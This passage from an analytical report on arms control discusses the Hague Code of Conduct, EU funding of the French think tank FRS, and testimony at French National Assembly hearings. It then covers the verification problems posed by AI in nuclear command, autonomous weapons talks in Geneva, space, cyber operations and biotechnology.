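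At the National Assembly hearing of February 2026, Serge Sur dismissed promises that nobody can check. He said China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first was merely declaratory and therefore worth nothing. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he also called the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines cosmetic because it has no verification procedures. He did not mention the Hague Code, but his reasoning would apply to it too.

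Yet Sur also praised the European confidence-building measures of the 1970s as a very great success, because they made each side's activities visible to the other. One step he recommended was to stop aiming nuclear weapons at particular sites. Outsiders cannot see such a change and a government can quickly reverse it, so he evidently does not reject every unverified promise.

Sur's objection applies more to the Code's annual policy declarations than to its launch notifications. Nobody can test a no-first-use pledge until there is a war, but satellites and radars can detect a missile launch, so a state with good sensors can compare the notice with what happens. Sur himself told the deputies that such national means are the best form of verification. His objection has more force for the many subscribers without early-warning satellites, which have to trust the notice or ask an ally.

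In *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Messmer (2026) makes a broader case for such measures. Governments that refuse a binding treaty may accept smaller steps, and officials in technical talks learn how the other side sees threats. New technologies strengthen the argument, because states are unlikely to share their software code with inspectors and may find it easier to agree on behaviour. Messmer also cites several European states' agreements with the Soviet Union on incidents at sea as evidence that rivals can accept such rules when relations are tense.

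Messmer proposes that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States agree to a common system of missile launch notification. Russia already has one notification agreement with China and another with the United States, so Messmer thinks a five-way version "ought to be achievable". China's response in August makes that look optimistic, although Beijing objected to an obligation to give notice and had given notice of its test. China might prefer a small agreement among nuclear powers to a Code it had no part in adopting.

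Such measures have had mixed results in South Asia. India and Pakistan have had an agreement since 2005 to notify each other of missile tests, along with hotlines and several other measures, but they still fought in May 2025. The military hotline helped them reach a ceasefire, while the one between their prime ministers is rarely used. Notifications can prevent a misunderstanding about a test, but they do little when a government has decided to strike.

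### The European mandate and its influence

The EU has supported the Code through six Council decisions since 2008. The latest, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of the Hague Code of Conduct* (2025), provides €1,099,446.40 over 36 months and assigns the work to FRS, supervised by the EU's foreign policy chief. The previous decision provided about €1 million until 2025, according to FRS's *Welcome Package* (2024). The new funding averages about €366,000 a year, equal to about a fifth of the subsidies in the foundation's 2024 accounts.

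This money pays for research papers, regional seminars, expert missions and events for diplomats. In August 2026, for example, FRS and an Indian institute held a workshop in Bengaluru on transparency in space activities. According to the FRS programme page, diplomats also visited Japan's Hokkaido Spaceport in September, which put the Code's provision for observers into practice.

FRS also manages the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the network behind Wright's paper, with five other institutes, including SIPRI and the VCDNP. Hautecouverture is a founding member of the network and has helped manage it since 2010, according to his biography at CDFAI, a Canadian institute. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/889 of 12 May 2025* (2025) supports the network's fifth phase.

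There is little evidence that the FRS proposals have changed policy. On 28 May 2026 the foundation organised a lunchtime event on hypersonic missiles during the subscribers' annual meeting in Vienna. The European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026), delivered the same day, condemned Russia's use of Kinzhal and Tsirkon against Ukraine but did not ask to bring hypersonic or cruise missiles into the Code. It suggested developing the Code's work on space instead. FRS authors had written about space, but the Code had already covered launchers for twenty years, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. After a Chinese test, 24 EU countries joined the appeal for 24 hours' notice, but FRS reported the appeal without claiming any part in it. Recruitment has also been slow, with two states, São Tomé and Príncipe and Qatar, joining while the 2023 decision was in force.

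The funding raises a question of independence. The 2023 paper on hypersonic missiles carries a disclaimer that it was produced with EU financial assistance, that FRS alone is responsible for the contents, and that they do not reflect the EU's position. This protects the EU from being held to the paper's views, but it does not show whether the funding affects what FRS researchers study or conclude. FRS has a mandate to promote universal subscription to the Code while its researchers assess how well the Code works. Under the 2025 decision, the Council also bases its evaluation of the project on the foundation's own reports.

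The papers are nonetheless frank about the Code's gaps, even calling one of its central distinctions fictitious. Any bias is more likely to appear in the range of options they cover. The summaries in the series discuss how to widen, strengthen or supplement the Code, but none discusses whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere. The foundation's unsigned comment of August 2026 gives the Code a "central role" in reducing strategic risks, which is generous given that the Code does not include China, has no deadline and does not define the missiles it covers. Outside confirmation is also harder to find than the number of publications suggests, because SIPRI and the VCDNP, which publish much of the other European work on the subject, belong to the same EU-funded network.

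## Artificial intelligence, cyber operations and space

Inspectors can count missiles, and even the dispute over gliders is about an object with a range, a payload and a flight path, whereas software has none of these. At the February 2026 hearing, the deputy Vincent Ledoux asked how anyone could regulate an algorithm or establish who was behind a cyberattack. Serge Sur replied that such vast questions were hard to answer briefly, and turned to confidence-building measures. The questions that Maitre and Delory raise about hypersonic missiles also apply to these technologies. But there is less to inspect, so more depends on what states declare.

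### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the chain of sensors, communication links, people and procedures through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. AI could enter this chain at many points, from sorting radar data to passing on an order or, in the extreme case, deciding to launch. Hautecouverture discussed the subject in a September 2019 article in the *Observatoire de la dissuasion*, FRS's bulletin on nuclear deterrence. Fayet (2023) quotes the article at length in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* and counts Hautecouverture among the most prolific French authors on AI and deterrence.

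Hautecouverture separates two debates. The first is whether AI is already destabilising nuclear relations or soon will, or whether such fears are premature. The second is whether AI is a danger to stability or an opportunity. He uses "stability" in the strict sense that nuclear states are convinced no adversary can disable their deterrent. The test of an AI application is therefore whether it encourages a state to use nuclear weapons first, or to enlarge or diversify its arsenal. He considers the matter controversial, though the literature describes more risks than opportunities.

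Automating early warning speeds up the detection of an attack, which in principle gives leaders more time to decide. But a government that doubts whether its forces would survive a first strike could use the same technology to prepare for launch on warning, firing before the incoming weapons land. A false alarm would then be far more dangerous. AI could also deepen doubts about survival. Corentin Brustlein, then at the French institute Ifri, pointed out that better analysis of intelligence could expose mobile launchers and submarines that had been relatively safe.

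A human decision-maker is only a partial safeguard. Hautecouverture notes that experts often worry less about machines replacing people than about people trusting an algorithm too much because it has been right many times before. An officer could then approve a mistaken warning while formally remaining in control.

He was more reassuring at the 2026 hearing. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he said that no autonomous strategic system exists today and that the question of autonomy goes back to the 1970s and 1980s. He warned against taking announcements at face value, particularly about China. He said that French and British strategic systems are extremely orthodox, and that weapons engineers have an almost visceral distrust of autonomous technology because it could damage the credibility of deterrence.

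The first claim depends on what "autonomous" means. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, would have to steer itself over very long distances, so the claim holds only if "autonomous" refers to the decision to attack. Autonomous machines may also support nuclear forces without carrying nuclear weapons. Fayet's examples are drones that escort French bombers and underwater vehicles that clear the route missile submarines take out of Brest.

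The point about engineers is stronger because it rests on a long-standing preference for proven systems and does not assume that AI will stay primitive. Hautecouverture also made it in 2019, but he asked then whether India, Pakistan and North Korea had the same safety culture, so his reassurance applies to the countries that worried him least.

French caution also limits discussion of AI in nuclear command. Fayet found no official document directly addressing the topic, and reports that most French officials in the field treat it as a non-subject. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the defence procurement agency, did tell deputies in January 2023 that other countries were already using AI to improve early warning, and that this did not undermine French deterrence. Fayet wants a more open discussion and calls the present approach "prudish".

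In her testimony of 1 April, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026), Maitre said that most research on AI and nuclear weapons concentrates on the launch decision, although few governments seriously consider giving up human control of it. In her view, the more immediate issues may lie in the many technical and less visible ways in which AI changes how armed forces conduct nuclear operations.

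### Why software is hard to verify

Software is harder to control than a rocket stage, which takes a factory to build. Anyone with access to a program can copy it in seconds, and its owner can replace it as soon as inspectors leave. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of an approved version and compare it on the next visit. A match would prove that the file had not changed, but the weapon might still run another program in combat. Inspecting the hardware would not help much either, since a software update can allow a remotely controlled drone to choose its own targets.

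Most of the underlying technology is dual-use. Software that finds vehicles in satellite images can help a city plan traffic or an army locate missile launchers. A 2017 French Senate report cited by Fayet warned that strategic breakthroughs could come from civilian programmes whose results were becoming easier to reproduce for military purposes. Banning the technology would therefore disrupt much civilian work, while inspectors enforcing a ban on military use alone would have to try to establish what its users intended.

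Reading a neural network's code would not be enough to establish how it behaves, because its behaviour depends on the data used to train it. A 2020 French military concept paper estimated that preparing this data takes nearly 70 to 80% of the time needed to design a network. According to Fayet's summary, the paper also warned that operators may find errors difficult to detect and diagnose, especially when one AI system feeds its output into another. Foreign inspectors would find this harder still because they would have less time and access.

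Inspectors would also learn too much. To prove that a system never fires without human approval, a state might have to give them access to its software, training data and communication links. A rival could use this knowledge to deceive the system or attack it through its network. Warhead inspections raise a similar conflict between proof and secrecy, but the inspector needs only a single answer about a physical object.

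AI can help verify other things, however. Fayet suggests it could search large numbers of satellite images for suspect nuclear sites and new arsenals.

### Limits on particular uses

These difficulties support the objection that AI is not a class of weapons. New START could cap warheads, but AI has no comparable unit to cap. The objection is convincing against numerical ceilings but much weaker against rules on what states do with the technology. Hautecouverture's broad definition of arms control already includes behaviour, and Maitre lists the use of AI in strategic operations among the possible subjects of new rules.

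Several governments have promised to keep people in the decision chain for nuclear launches and to refuse full automation. Maitre told the deputies that others cannot verify these promises, but that the promises show a strong will to establish a norm. She singled out a joint declaration by the United States and China during the Biden administration, because China has traditionally resisted arms control and other forms of restraint. Many observers saw the declaration as a significant first step.

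Sur's objection to unverifiable declarations applies here, since satellites cannot show whether a person or a program approved an order. Maitre also remarks that few governments want to automate the decision, so the promise mostly rules out something they did not intend to do. It could still reassure rivals who fear the worst about each other's systems and make a later change of policy more awkward.

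A promise limited to the final decision would not cover a faulty warning that an officer approves without checking. At the NPT review conference before Fayet's survey, France, Britain and the United States proposed a broader commitment to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, this would extend to the data a president relies on. It would also be harder to apply, because early-warning systems already process far more data than a person can examine, and governments would have to agree on what human involvement means at each stage.

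Hautecouverture argued in 2019 that nuclear powers' ignorance of one another's technological development is itself a risk, and that AI will improve stability only if they coordinate to avoid new asymmetries. These states could declare more than a principle. For example, they could explain which functions they automate and how people confirm a warning, without sharing any code.

General Pierre Réal, whose 2019 study Fayet also quotes, thought that a country might hold back for fear of uncontrolled escalation if it believed its adversary's automated system was unstable. Uncertainty about AI would then add to deterrence, so some governments may prefer to stay vague about their systems. Fayet nevertheless recommends a joint statement by the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT on keeping humans in the loop, backed by strong means of communication in a crisis.

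### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva conference

Hautecouverture made his remarks on strategic systems in reply to a question from the deputy Pierre Pribetich about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Most of these weapons would be conventional, so the absence of autonomous nuclear systems offers little reassurance about a battlefield full of drones. Sur answered that autonomous weapons were a marginal issue compared with the massive violations of humanitarian law in every current conflict.

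The *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) of the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises on military ethics, distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA in French) from lethal weapons that include some autonomy but remain under human control (SALIA). The committee is less concerned about automating minor functions than about automating decisions and command. France's position rests on the distinction between SALA and SALIA. It says that it will not develop SALA, but it has not ruled out SALIA, where the argument is about how much human control is enough.

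FRS and Ifri form the consortium behind an observatory of future conflicts, which works under the direction of the French army, navy and air force staffs. *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022), written for that observatory, examines what is at stake as weapons become more autonomous. De Rochegonde wrote for Ifri, and her views are not those of FRS.

Pribetich thought the French position ambiguous and asked whether Paris would support a legally binding instrument. Calothy, speaking for the foreign ministry, denied that it was ambiguous but did not answer the question directly. She said that France wants to respect humanitarian law and protect its own security, and that it will not give up important developments unilaterally in the hope that hostile states will do the same. She added that a human must always make the final decision.

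Nine months later, governments had a chance to start negotiating such an instrument. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers, held its seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not France, led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

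*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties, which decide by consensus, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday. After an all-night session that ran into Saturday 21 November, it still rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding.

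The parties never got as far as negotiating a verification method, so the lack of one was not what stopped the conference. As with the Hague Code, a single government could block stricter obligations. States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, but Russia and other reluctant military powers would probably stay out. Meanwhile, the weapons are spreading. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that armed forces were already using autonomous technology on the battlefield, including AI in choosing targets.

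### Satellites and hypersonic weapons

In their 2023 paper, Maitre and Delory point out that hypersonic weapons depend on satellites, so rules for either must take account of the other. The attacker needs satellites to find distant targets, especially moving ones, and to help guide the missile. The defender needs them to detect the launch and track the glider. Each side therefore has a reason to attack the other's satellites early in a war.

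A ban on anti-satellite weapons would protect the early-warning satellites that make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also protect the satellites that guide the long-range conventional strikes Russia and China fear from the United States. This complicates any bargain, because Russia and China might demand limits on those strikes in return, while the United States might refuse to limit its missiles as long as its satellites remained vulnerable.

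Fayet lists five strategic functions that an attack in orbit could disrupt: navigation, precise timing, Earth observation, long-range communications and early warning. France has no early-warning system of its own, but in his speech of 2 March President Macron named early warning as one of three fields for closer European cooperation. At the April hearing Olivier Zajec, a strategy scholar at the University of Lyon 3, explained that a conventional strike near a radar that is part of a country's nuclear deterrent means something quite different from an ordinary tactical strike. The same would be true of a strike on a satellite that warns of nuclear attack.

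The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional anti-satellite weapons. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and France made the same commitment later that year. Others can check such a promise fairly well because destroying a satellite leaves debris that radars can track.

Less violent actions are harder to judge. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the owner of a jammed or hacked satellite may at first suspect a technical fault. Rules for such actions would have to concern behaviour, for example by requiring states to announce close approaches or keep a minimum distance. The Hague Code does not help, because its notifications cover launches and not what happens in orbit. FRS's missile specialists have mostly approached space through the subject of launches,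 and their papers do not show which rules for orbit its space specialists, such as Xavier Pasco, would favour.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are even harder to declare than AI systems. An attacker needs a flaw in someone else's software and secret access to it. Once either becomes known, the target can repair the flaw, so a state that published its capabilities would destroy them. UN members endorsed voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging critical infrastructure, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists cover some intrusion software. Neither lets outsiders check what a government keeps in reserve.

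FRS positions on cyber norms are less clear than those on AI. When drawing on Hautecouverture's 2019 article, Fayet treats cyberattacks mainly as a danger to nuclear forces, which are built to be resilient but would probably still be made less effective by a massive attack. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command would address this danger directly. But intrusions for spying and for sabotage begin in much the same way, so the victim could find a breach without knowing whether the other side had broken its promise.

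At the April hearing, Zajec described the wider problem that the American analyst Rebecca Hersman calls "wormhole escalation", in which a crisis jumps suddenly between once-separate areas instead of escalating step by step. A technical incident might then look like preparation for an attack. Zajec recommended clearer signals, robust diplomatic channels and better knowledge of adversaries, which would help even before anyone could prove who was responsible.

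Besides the difficulty of attribution, the military usefulness of cyberattacks is an obstacle to restraint. Calothy told the deputies that the Americans themselves had acknowledged that their strike on Venezuela would have been much harder without a cyberattack to block the country's defences first. Attribution was not a problem in that case, but a government that finds such attacks so useful has little reason to give them up. She added that no treaty currently protects France against hybrid attacks, which combine cyber operations with other hostile acts short of open war.

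### Biotechnology

At the February hearing it was again the ministry, not FRS, that discussed biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans them, but it has no inspectorate like the one that enforces the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. Sur called the chemical treaty the most complete arms control instrument because it combines very intrusive verification with sanctions. Calothy considered biological weapons perhaps the most unpredictable arms and the hardest to grasp, and said that Russia was blocking the institutions meant to control them.

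Advances in biotechnology make compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention harder to verify, because a laboratory can use the same equipment and organisms to develop a vaccine or a weapon. The United States maintains that AI will make it possible to ensure compliance, but Calothy commented that nobody knows how. Software might pick out suspicious purchases or publications, but inspectors would still need the right to enter the laboratory, which the convention does not give them.
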